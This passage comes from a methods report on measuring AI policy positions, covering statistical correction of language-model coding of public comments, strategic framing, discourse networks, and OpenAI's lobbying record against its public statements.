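| Other comments the model wrongly counts | 12 | 60 |
| Model's total | 332 | 440 |

The model labels 91% of the comments correctly, and its overall total of 772 is close to the true 800. But its labels put support at 33% among companies and 44% among advocacy groups, when the true difference is zero. This false gap would be statistically significant, at about five standard errors. Collecting more comments would shrink the standard error without removing the gap.

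The same thing happens with scores, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives for two equally large groups. If the model scores one group too high by *δ*/2 and the other too low by *δ*/2, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by *δ*. On a scale from 0 to 100, scoring advocacy groups three points too high and companies three points too low adds six points to the estimated gap between them.

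### Correcting the codes with a random sample

In one simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), the automated codes were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The paper proposes design-based supervised learning, which estimates the model's errors from a random hand-coded sample and then subtracts them.

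In its simplest form, each document that a person has coded gets the value

corrected code = model's code + (human code − model's code) / *π*

where *π* is the probability that the document was chosen for hand coding. All other documents keep the model's code. (Egami and colleagues replace the model's code with a prediction based on it and on other facts about the document, which can make the estimate more precise.)

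Suppose people code 100 random comments from each group in the example, so *π* is 0.1 and each sampled comment stands for ten. Among the companies, they find eight supporters that the model missed and one comment it wrongly counted as supportive. The corrected total is 332 + 10 × (8 − 1) = 402. Among the advocacy groups, they find two missed supporters and six wrongly counted comments, so the corrected total is 440 + 10 × (2 − 6) = 400 and the false gap almost disappears.

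The corrected gap has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because it depends on 200 hand-coded comments. Using those comments alone would give a margin of about 13 points. The model's codes therefore narrow the margin, and more accurate codes would narrow it further.

The method works no matter how biased the model is, as long as the researcher controls the sampling and every document has some chance of selection. Sampling only the letters that are easiest to find would break these conditions. The selection probabilities can differ between documents. With the AI Action Plan comments, for example, a researcher could hand-code all 16 from Big Tech (*π* = 1) and a few percent of those from civil society.

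Unequal sampling also helps with rare positions. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives the example of a category that covers 13% of the documents, where the model misses 55% of the documents in that category. A simple random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of the missed cases, and the correction would depend on those few. Someone studying support for audits could oversample comments that mention audits or evaluators but that the model coded as "no position".

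*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests hand-coding 5–10% of a collection. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) demonstrates two software packages, dsl and ppi_py, that use the hand-coded sample to correct estimates based on the model's codes. If the model provides a probability for each code, the researcher should keep it. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), using the probabilities instead of only the most likely code can make the corrected estimates more efficient.

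### How the choice of model and prompt changes conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often automated coding leads researchers to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, then used the 13 million resulting codes to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human codes, and with small models half did. Some models and prompts led to wrong conclusions more than 65% of the time on tasks involving ideology or frames, which are the closest to coding AI policy statements.

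More capable models made fewer mistakes but still made many. The models are more than a year old, so current ones may do better, but confirming that would take a hand-coded sample. Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style of prompt was reliably safer. But a different model or wording could change an individual result. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94% of cases where the human codes showed none, and reversed the direction in 68% of cases where there was a real difference.

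An advocate who wanted to show that the public supports preemption could try a few prompts and publish only the one that gave that result, and readers would have no way to tell. The best protection is to fix the model version, prompt and codebook before comparing groups, and to report every combination tried.

Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic than Egami and colleagues about correction. They found that using 100 human codes alone kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and model codes without correcting them. Correction also reduced false findings to the expected level, but it made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. So a corrected analysis that finds a difference deserves some trust, but one that finds none may be too imprecise to detect it. In the example above, a true gap of five points would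 usually go undetected.

### Whose views models reproduce

Most stakeholders never comment on most items, so researchers might ask a model what a silent union or company would have said. *DOCKET* tested something close to this by comparing model-written comments with real ones. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a claim that a human commenter had made, although 65–82% of their frames and writing styles matched those of human commenters.

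The models also agreed with some groups of stakeholders more than others. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and labour unions 38% of the time. One Llama model agreed with unions only 26% of the time. GPT-5 was more even, at 68% for industry and 61% for labour. Human commenters agreed with each other 75% of the time overall. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of stakeholder changed its agreement with each group by at most a few points. GPT-5 mini opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its claims, compared with 30% for people.

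Other models judged most of these matches, so the percentages are themselves automated measurements. Human reviewers checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and found about 95% correct.

A model that generates moderate opinions may still code an angry letter correctly, since writing a comment is a different task from coding one. But the results are a good reason not to fill gaps in a dataset with a model's guesses. The same tendency toward moderation might also lead models to code outright opposition as "oppose unless amended", especially when a letter is vague. A researcher should compare the hand-coded sample with the model's codes separately for unions, companies and advocacy groups.

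Another concern is that the models come from companies that are also stakeholders. In the Harvard study, a Google model classified comments from Google and its competitors. There seems to be no published test of whether models code their own makers more favourably, but a panel of models could provide one. Suppose Gemini gives Google's letters a strictness score of 60 and the other models average 50. Gemini may score every company high. If it also scores the other companies eight points above the rest of the panel, only two of the ten points are specific to Google.

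This test can't detect a bias that all the models share. Gara compared American and Chinese models and found little difference, but noted that they could still share a prior. In AI policy, most models in a panel would come from developers that the laws under debate would regulate. If those models all read developers' letters charitably, adding another developer's model would not help detect the bias.

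Language models are a sensible way to code the thousands of comments from individuals and small organisations, with a random sample coded by hand. People should code the AI companies' own statements, because there are few of them, readers will care most about them, and two coders could get through the 16 Big Tech comments in a few days.

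## Strategic framing and the gap between words and conduct

Coding can at best establish what a stakeholder said it wanted, but legislators often need to know more. If a company promises to drop its opposition once an audit clause is removed, legislators have to judge whether it will keep the promise or find another objection.

Leifeld writes in *Discourse Network Analysis* (2017) that organisations make public claims about policy to show voters and possible allies where they stand, to win others over, or to learn from others when a subject is technically difficult. None of these purposes requires an organisation to reveal the least it would accept. According to *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2019), participants also adopt claims from their own coalition, sometimes try out claims from outside it, and move away from claims that their opponents make. If five associations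 start warning about the same clause in the same month, some of them may only be repeating what their allies said.

### Strategic statements and their rival explanations

Four strategies come up often in lobbying. Each has a more innocent explanation that would produce the same words.

| Strategy | Rival explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Telling each audience what it wants to hear | The audiences asked about different proposals | Statements on the same item to both audiences, close together in time |
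| Asking for more than it expects to get | It wanted everything it asked for, and new facts or a new text changed its mind | Whether it said in advance what it would settle for |
| Letting an association make an unpopular argument | The association overruled the member, as ITI did with Anthropic over chip exports | The member's own letters, or its resignation |
| Backing a weak rule to forestall a strict one | It prefers the weak rule to both the strict one and no rule | Whether it still backs the weak rule when the strict one has no chance |

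The spatial model used earlier shows why the last strategy is hard to detect. Suppose a company wants a strictness of 10 on the scale from 0 to 100. Left to itself, it would choose no law (0) over a weak bill at 40, because no law is 10 points away and the bill is 30. But suppose that if the weak bill fails, legislators will pass a strict bill at 80 with probability *p*, and otherwise pass nothing. The company's expected distance from what it wants is then

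10(1 − *p*) + 70*p* = 10 + 60*p*

which exceeds 30 when *p* is more than a third. Above that point the company sincerely asks for the weak bill, and its letter could be identical to one from a company that wants a strictness of 40 and would support the bill in any case. If the strict bill then dies, the first company should lose interest and the second should not.

A change of tone over several years is just as ambiguous. In 2020 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that good regulation would "consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In 2025 he said that successful policy addresses risks "without stymying innovation". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which quotes both remarks, scored AI executives' public texts over time and found that most had moved sharply towards a pro-technology doctrine. The scores alone cannot show whether the executives'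 convictions changed or only their language. Pichai did not call for a particular law in either remark, so a coder would record a new frame for him but no new position.

### Coding frames apart from positions

The coder should record the position first, using only the sentences that ask for something, and then list the reasons in a separate column. That column needs room for several frames, because advocates rarely rely on one. In an OpenAI post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) asks states to pass laws that mirror one another until Congress sets a national standard, and uses at least four frames to support the request. Lehane argues that differing state laws would be hard for regulators to enforce, would confuse consumers, and would use up money that start-ups could spend on safety. Lehane also argues that uniform rules would help the United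 States keep its lead and get AI tools to people defending computer networks.

The same frame can also support opposite requests, and "patchwork" is the best example. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" while testifying for Illinois's SB 3444, according to PPC Land. The bill would protect AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions. Both sides talked about preventing disasters. OpenAI told reporters that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm, while one critic, Weil, told Fortune (2026) that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in exchange for very little.

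| Frame | Who used it | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | President Trump, 2025 | Override state AI laws |
| Patchwork | Anthropic, 2025 | Pass a state AI law, SB 53 |
| Patchwork | OpenAI, 2026 | Pass a state bill that limits liability |
| American leadership | Sam Altman, 2025 | No government approval before release |
| American leadership | OpenAI, July 2026 | A national standard that includes independent audits |
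| Serious harm | OpenAI, 2026 | Protect developers that meet the bill's conditions |
| Serious harm | Weil, 2026 | Keep developers liable |

Once both columns exist, the researcher can count how often each frame appears with each position. If 80% of the letters that mention a patchwork support preemption, the word is a decent clue to a letter's position, but a program that relied on it would misclassify the other 20%. Those include the letters from stakeholders with unusual combinations of views, the people advocates most want to find when they look for allies.

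Frames can also stay the same while positions or laws change. According to CAIS (2026), the German research centre where Anne Goldmann works, she and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI were very stable between 2020 and 2024, with little change even after the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same period, legislators substantially rewrote the AI Act's treatment of general-purpose systems. Someone who used frames to track the Parliament's positions would have missed this change.

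### Discourse network analysis

Discourse network analysis shows who argues on the same side by linking actors to the claims they accept or reject. In Leifeld's scheme the coder records four things for each statement: the actor, the claim (which Leifeld calls a concept), whether the actor accepts or rejects it, and the date. Two simple counts then describe any pair of actors:

congruence = claims both accept + claims both reject

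conflict = claims one accepts and the other rejects

Among the invented stakeholders in the scaling example, the advocacy group and the trade association agree only on incident reporting, so their congruence is 1 and their conflict is 5. The developer and the open-source foundation have a congruence of 4 and a conflict of 2. The research institute, which made one statement, has a congruence of 1 and a conflict of 0 with each of the others. A program can draw these links as a network and look for clusters of actors with high congruence, which are possible coalitions.

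The researcher needs to record whether actors agree, because linking them merely for discussing the same subjects would make opponents look like close allies. The advocacy group would share six subjects with the trade association, as many as it shares with the consumer group.

The result also depends on which claims coders record. Leifeld points out that if they record the arguments for and against a single proposal, two opposing camps will appear by design, whereas if they record support for different policy instruments, more than two coalitions can emerge. For AI policy, it makes sense to build one network from positions and another from frames. Anthropic and President Trump would be linked through "patchwork" in the frame network but in conflict over preemption in the position network. Pairs that are close in one network and far apart in the other deserve a closer look, because at least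 one of them may have borrowed language that its audience likes.

*Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem* (Lemke, Trein and Varone, 2024) seems to be the largest application to AI policy. It uses 6,421 hand-coded statements that German parties, ministries, companies, interest groups and scientists made between November 2017 and November 2019. Of these, 3,762 came from a government consultation, 2,081 from parliamentary debates and 578 from newspapers. Most actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. In the newspapers, the health ministry discussed AI only in relation to health and the transport ministry only in relation to transport, while the chancellery and two other ministries connected it to several fields.

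Lemke and colleagues coded which issues each actor raised, such as labour or civil rights, but not whether the actor supported a proposal. Their network therefore can't be used to identify coalitions for and against a law. A union and an employers' association that both raised labour would be linked to it in the same way, even if they disagreed. They also found that technology was prominent in the newspapers and the consultation, whereas members of parliament talked more about government operations and international cooperation. This difference is only weak evidence that speakers adapt to their audience, because the speakers also differed between sources. Ministries, for instance, appeared only in the newspapers.

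*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025), a conference paper, applies the method to Chinese news coverage of AI governance from 2013 onwards. State control of the press affects whose statements appear in that coverage. The cost of hand-coding is the main obstacle to larger studies. *Revisiting the Exit from Nuclear Energy in Germany with NLP* (2024) notes that long or comparative studies are often possible only in large, well-funded projects, and tests whether software can reproduce a hand-coded network. The language models discussed earlier could do much of this coding, but researchers would again need a hand-coded sample.

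### What OpenAI told different audiences

Discourse networks contain only what a stakeholder chose to say in public. A researcher can compare those statements with what the stakeholder told other audiences, its private texts that have since become public, its spending and binding commitments, and its later conduct. These comparisons may show whether the stakeholder meant what it said. OpenAI is a good test case because its record is long and covers all four.

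| Date | Setting | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Unpublished paper for EU officials | Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default |
| May 2023 | Altman's Senate testimony | An agency that licenses the most powerful models |
| March 2025 | Policy proposal | Protection from state rules and some liability, in return for voluntary federal review |
| 2025 | Altman's testimony | No requirement for government approval |
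| August 2025 | Letter to Governor Newsom | Count the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance with state rules |
| Spring 2026 | Testimony in Illinois | Pass SB 3444, which limits liability |
| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | Mandatory federal testing, and a federal law that overrides the states |
| July 2026 | Online post | Matching state laws until Congress acts |
| August 2026 | Request to California | Strengthen SB 53 |

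On 16 May 2023 Altman proposed an agency that could license the most powerful AI systems and "take that license away". Later that month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then withdrew the warning. The two statements are compatible because they concern different laws. A company can want licences for a few very powerful models and still object to the European draft, which at the time could have put strict duties on much weaker ones.

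### What OpenAI wrote in private

The private texts are more informative. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) obtained records of OpenAI's contacts with the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, which would bring strict duties on transparency and human oversight. A Commission source said the employees did not explain what regulation they would like instead.

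In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper. The company wrote that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and to rely instead on the Act's labelling rules for AI-generated content. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. After describing its own safety measures at length, it appeared to suggest these should be enough to avoid the high-risk label.

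The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the disputed amendment and gave makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

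The record clearly supports the claim that OpenAI lobbied to narrow the Act. A coder should give OpenAI's request to narrow a specific, binding rule on its own products more weight than its general support for regulation. The evidence that OpenAI lobbied this way while publicly calling for regulation is weaker than the headlines suggest. The paper is eight months older than the Senate testimony, and the only later meeting that Perrigo describes, on 31 March 2023, was a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features. The documents also don't show that Altman was insincere in May 2023, or that OpenAI's lobbying caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had lobbied to loosen the same rules, and some legislators may have agreed with them already.

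### What US lobbying reports contain

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby the federal government file public reports that name their lobbyists, the topics and often the bills they lobbied on, and the amount spent. Lorenz and colleagues noted that these reports rarely show which side a client took. In the blog post *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier describes a lobbying firm that Microsoft paid $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The firm listed AI in the same entry as cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader can't tell how much of the money was spent on AI or which side Microsoft took.

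Searching the reports for keywords adds more errors. cainhillier found that "safety" could refer to children's safety online or to AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and that nearly all early mentions of preemption were about banks and other financial institutions.

Even a precise topic in a lobbying report can cover opposite requests. Anthropic supported bills in Congress to tighten controls on chip exports. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which forced it to take models offline and negotiate. If its lobbyists list "export controls", they may have asked for stricter rules on chips, looser rules on the company's own models, or both. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also lists export controls.

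In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. These lobbyists had 1,024 clients, and companies or business groups accounted for 82% of the pairings between a lobbyist and a client. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in even one lobbying report, but misses those who wrote something vaguer, such as "energy infrastructure". It therefore measures how many organisations care about AI in general, and we can learn little from it about AI safety law.

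Spending has grown as well. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). For 2026, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) give these figures for individual companies:

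| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Some of the topics listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Child safety, privacy, AI transparency |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Child safety, copyright, chips |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million | Export controls, military procurement, AI safety standards |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing |

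Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier.

The reports don't record which side the money supports, so they cannot back up the claim Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic, whose spending grew fastest among the companies in the table, is a counterexample because it has endorsed state safety laws. It spent more than four times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, though much of the increase probably had nothing to do with safety law, because the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

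Federal lobbying reports are more useful in combination with other sources. If a company's report names a bill and the company has also published a letter on it, the researcher can take the direction of its position from the letter and treat the report as evidence that the company cares about the bill. If there is no letter, the right code is "active, direction unknown". The reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where the fights over SB 53 and the Illinois bills took place.

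### Political committees and voluntary codes

Election spending reveals slightly more, because a committee that pays for advertising has to support or oppose someone. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, estimates in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. It describes the donations as an open effort to elect candidates who will advance the donors' preferred policies.

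The total can't show what those policies are. It combines money from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have disagreed about state safety laws, and it mixes company gifts with personal ones such as Greg Brockman's. Some of the groups also do not disclose their donors. It would be better to code the candidates each committee supports or attacks. If a committee mostly attacks legislators who sponsored safety laws and spares others from the same party, that is good evidence of what its donors oppose. Support for incumbents in safe seats from both parties is weaker evidence, because it mainly buys goodwill.

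Signing a voluntary code is another way for a company to back its words. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, as it had told Newsom it would, and Meta refused. Signing is a smaller commitment than it might seem, though, because the AI Act's duties apply to companies whether they sign or not. OpenAI's signature shows that it accepted this way of meeting the duties, but not that it would have supported imposing them.

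### Whether positions predict later acts

The last test is to write down what a stated position implies and compare it with later conduct. Altman's 2023 proposal implied that OpenAI would support government approval for powerful models. By 2025 he opposed such approval. The June 2026 blueprint would make developers submit models for federal testing before release, but the testers could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Developers could also release a model if the agency missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government stop a model that fails testing. So the 2023 position was a poor guide to OpenAI's later conduct, perhaps because the company changed its mind or had never expected Congress to act.

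Other positions were more consistent. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies which let a federal institute review their models voluntarily should get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. In August it asked California for similar treatment. SB 3444 in Illinois, which it backed in 2026, would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules, according to Quartz (2026). The June blueprint would write the main state laws into federal law and then override the states. Throughout, OpenAI wanted one set of rules on frontier safety, preferably federal. Its offer in return grew from voluntary review in 2025 to mandatory testing, outside audits and incident reporting in 2026. A demand repeated to several audiences and in several frames is better evidence of a preference than any single statement.

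OpenAI's position on liability is harder to determine. The company supported Illinois's SB 3444 in the spring, and in its June blueprint it endorsed liability for severe harms with no "blanket safe harbor". It may have reconsidered after criticism of the bill. The two positions may also be compatible, since the bill's liability shield depends on meeting conditions and so is arguably not a blanket one. The blueprint has only one principle on liability, so coders should record "unclear" until OpenAI supports or opposes a specific liability clause.

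OpenAI says it has been building a national standard from the states up, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". In his July post, Lehane names safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the core of that standard, and warns states against "policy creep". A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had collaborated with legislators in California and New York on their laws. Reports that it lobbied against SB 53 are in tension with this claim but don't necessarily contradict it, since lobbying against a draft and helping to rewrite it can be the same activity. According to an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode (2026), both laws largely reflect OpenAI's preferred policies after "substantial input" from its lobbyists. The lobbyists' role in California may be smaller than that implies, since SB 53 grew out of an independent expert report (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

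The July post implied that OpenAI would resist additions to the common core. A month later, the company asked California for one, the monitoring of models during training. The request followed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, which may explain the change. OpenAI has also promised to keep supporting state legislation until Congress acts. The 2027 state legislative sessions will show whether it supports bills it did not help shape.

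### Preferences or stated positions

Some researchers would measure only what stakeholders say. Leifeld studies public statements themselves, because only claims that reach an audience can influence a debate. Anyone can check a coded position against its source, and legislators can hold a company to what it said. An organisation may not have a single preference behind its statements, since its policy staff, founders and engineers can want different things.

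Others try to infer preferences, as Crosson and colleagues did from groups' positions on bills. How far this is justified depends on how much a speaker stands to lose by making a statement. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a company does or does not want licensing. If 50% of companies that want licensing would praise it in a speech, and 40% of those that don't would do the same, the speech raises the probability that the company wants licensing only from 50% to 56%. An endorsement of a particular licensing bill just before a close vote is stronger evidence. If 30% of the companies that want licensing would give one, and only 5% of the others would, it raises the probability from 50% to 86%. But nobody knows these percentages, and researchers who assume different ones will reach different conclusions from the same record.

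Stated positions are enough to predict who will testify against a bill, but a study of influence also has to consider preferences. Suppose an association asks for no law but privately expects one with a strictness of 40 and would be happy with it. If the legislature passes that law, comparing it with the association's letters would show a defeat, although the association got what it wanted. Researchers who compare lobbyists' demands with the final law should therefore repeat the calculation assuming that some groups asked for a more extreme outcome than they wanted, and report whether the winners change.

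## What the measurements show about the AI governance debate

Few studies have measured positions on AI law. The only one that scores hundreds of organisations on identical questions uses answers from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Evidence for later years comes from people reading testimony, comments and company proposals. This evidence covers the current disputes better but is much harder to count.

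### What 505 organisations told the European Commission

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used responses to the European Commission's February to June 2020 consultation on its AI White Paper. Of the 1,216 responses, it excluded 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. The remaining 505 came from 201 businesses and business associations, 109 NGOs, 85 academic institutions and 110 others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

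Two scales were built from the closed questions. The first averages six ratings of concern about AI, such as that it might endanger safety, discriminate, or make it harder for victims to get compensation. The second averages six ratings of mandatory requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight, and clear rules on liability and safety. Each rating runs from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important").

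| Group | Concern | Strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business scored significantly lower than the other groups on both scales. The difference also appeared when Tallberg and colleagues analysed each question separately, controlled for differences between countries, or left out the many groups based in Belgium.

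Business scored lowest on strictness, but its score was still high. A respondent who rates one requirement "very important" and the other five one step lower averages 4.17, almost exactly the business score. The NGO average is so close to the maximum that a respondent who gave five requirements a 5 and the sixth a 3 would fall below it. Because 5 is the highest possible answer, an NGO that wants human oversight of an AI system and one that wants the system banned might both choose it. The real gap between business and NGOs may therefore be wider than the 0.54 points on the strictness scale.

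The questions also invited high scores. Respondents were asked how important a requirement was, but not what they would give up for it. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation seemed to emphasise concerns more than opportunities. The wording on liability is especially awkward, because a company that wants clear but light liability rules can truthfully rate "clear" rules as very important, and its answer will be scored as support for strictness. In its written comments, the European branch of the trade association CCIA warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

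Tallberg and colleagues argue that the main conflict over AI law is between innovation and protection, but none of their twelve questions makes respondents choose between the two. The consultation asked whether the rules should cover only high-risk systems, which is closer to that choice, but the scales leave that question out. All six requirements were easy items in the terms of item response theory, like incident reporting in the invented example.

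These faults affect the level of the scores more than the order of the groups. Everyone answered the same questions, so one-sided wording can't easily explain why businesses scored lower than NGOs. But the overall strictness average of 4.5 is poor evidence that these organisations wanted a strict law. In June 2023, when the European Parliament was considering a concrete text, about 150 business executives signed an open letter asking for laxer rules.

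Technology companies and associations made up 52 of the 201 businesses. They were about 0.4 points less concerned than other businesses, though the difference was only weakly significant, and they scored about the same on strictness (4.06 against 4.22). The estimate of their concern was also less certain. Tallberg and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more diverse views, but the small number of technology respondents would produce some of that uncertainty anyway.

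Tallberg and colleagues also expected business to be further apart from NGOs and unions in countries with a strong AI industry, because companies there have more to gain from permissive European rules, and NGOs and unions there are more likely to have come across the harms. They measured the industry's strength with the commercial part of the Global AI Index, which covers things like start-ups and investment. Between the weakest and strongest countries on the index, the predicted score for business fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 on concern and from 4.4 to 4.1 on strictness, roughly half the average gap between business and NGOs.

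NGOs had little room to score higher, so a matching rise among them might not have shown up on the scale. The result is also less certain than the basic difference between groups, because the sample covers at most 27 countries, and those with strong AI industries differ from the rest in many other ways.

The scores that Tallberg and colleagues call preferences are ratings that organisations gave publicly to a regulator. They are good evidence of how types of organisation differed in 2020, among those that identified themselves and filled in the form.

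### Six Senate hearings

Leach studied the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, covering 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. The study groups passages of about three lines into themes and does not assign scores. Three ideas recurred among industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and the success of American AI companies serves American values and interests.

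All three are frames in the sense used earlier, and witnesses who shared them asked for different things. At the first hearing, Sam Altman proposed licensing powerful models. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, so he evidently accepted the first idea. But he and Yoshua Bengio, who testified alongside him, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which is hard to reconcile with the second idea. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said at their hearing that he didn't think a pause was going to happen.

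Leach argues that industry supplied these ideas and senators adopted them. Some of the evidence supports this. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Other examples are weaker. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, that the AI genie is out of the bottle with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken the image from Dally's testimony.

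The study is useful for finding frames but not for measuring how common they were. Leach coded alone and gives examples instead of counts. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so several witnesses had little reason to discuss the most powerful models. Looking for shared ideas also tends to understate disagreement.

The idea that nobody can slow AI down has since become less widely accepted in the industry. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also testified at the second hearing, proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture.

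### What organisations asked for in the AI Action Plan

The Harvard study covered nearly all the comments on the White House's AI Action Plan. A review by IAPP, published when the plan came out in July 2025, concentrates on some 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, universities, professional associations and state and local bodies. (IAPP had also filed a comment.)

Some of the organisations shared the administration's focus on innovation, while others wanted stronger federal guardrails. Many on both sides asked for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry, and the plan included all of these. It also gave high priority to matters that few organisations had raised, such as opposition to "woke AI". Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money.

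The plan omits three of the organisations' most common priorities: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented also raised copyright. Even organisations that wanted streamlined rules recognised some need for guardrails.

IAPP gives no number for any of these themes, so "common" could mean 100 organisations or 500, and it doesn't describe how the reviewers read the comments. The overlap between the comments and the plan is weak evidence of influence, since the administration already wanted data centres before it asked for comments. The plan's omissions may also have had other causes. It contains no proposals for legislation, which may explain why it leaves out a privacy law. The omission of copyright is harder to explain that way, because President Trump discussed copyright in the speech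 announcing the plan and said that enforcement should not go so far as to hold back innovation.

### What three governments did with their comments

Aaronson and Moreno asked what happened to public comments after governments collected them. The three consultations they studied differed a good deal in how long people had to respond and in who responded.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
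|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models with downloadable weights | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap |
| Period | Five weeks, early 2024 | Nine weeks, mid-2023 | Nine days, early 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% |
| Published result | A report that mentions the comments | A response linking comments to planned measures | A final roadmap, six days after the deadline |

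The American agency asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia did not attach its draft to the announcement, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia also held roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants.

Aaronson and Moreno rated each government on a standard scale of public participation, from informing people to letting them decide. All three informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged what it said, but none reached the next level, "responsive". Colombia's ministry told Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones. But the final roadmap keeps the draft's structure and content and marks no changes, so nobody can check that claim.

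The rating seems harsh on Australia. Its interim response answered particular submissions by name, and the government set up a temporary expert group after people asked for specialised oversight. A government can also listen carefully and disagree. To show that officials ignored the public, a study would need to code what commenters asked for and compare it with the final policy. Aaronson and Moreno did not do this, though their evidence on who responded is stronger.

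### Five AI companies in 2026

In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared proposals by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta in early November 2026. They grouped positions under pacing (whether anyone should be able to slow or stop AI development), development and disclosure (including audits), and collective action (including preemption). They used one to three documents per company, and the only one for Microsoft dates from 2023.

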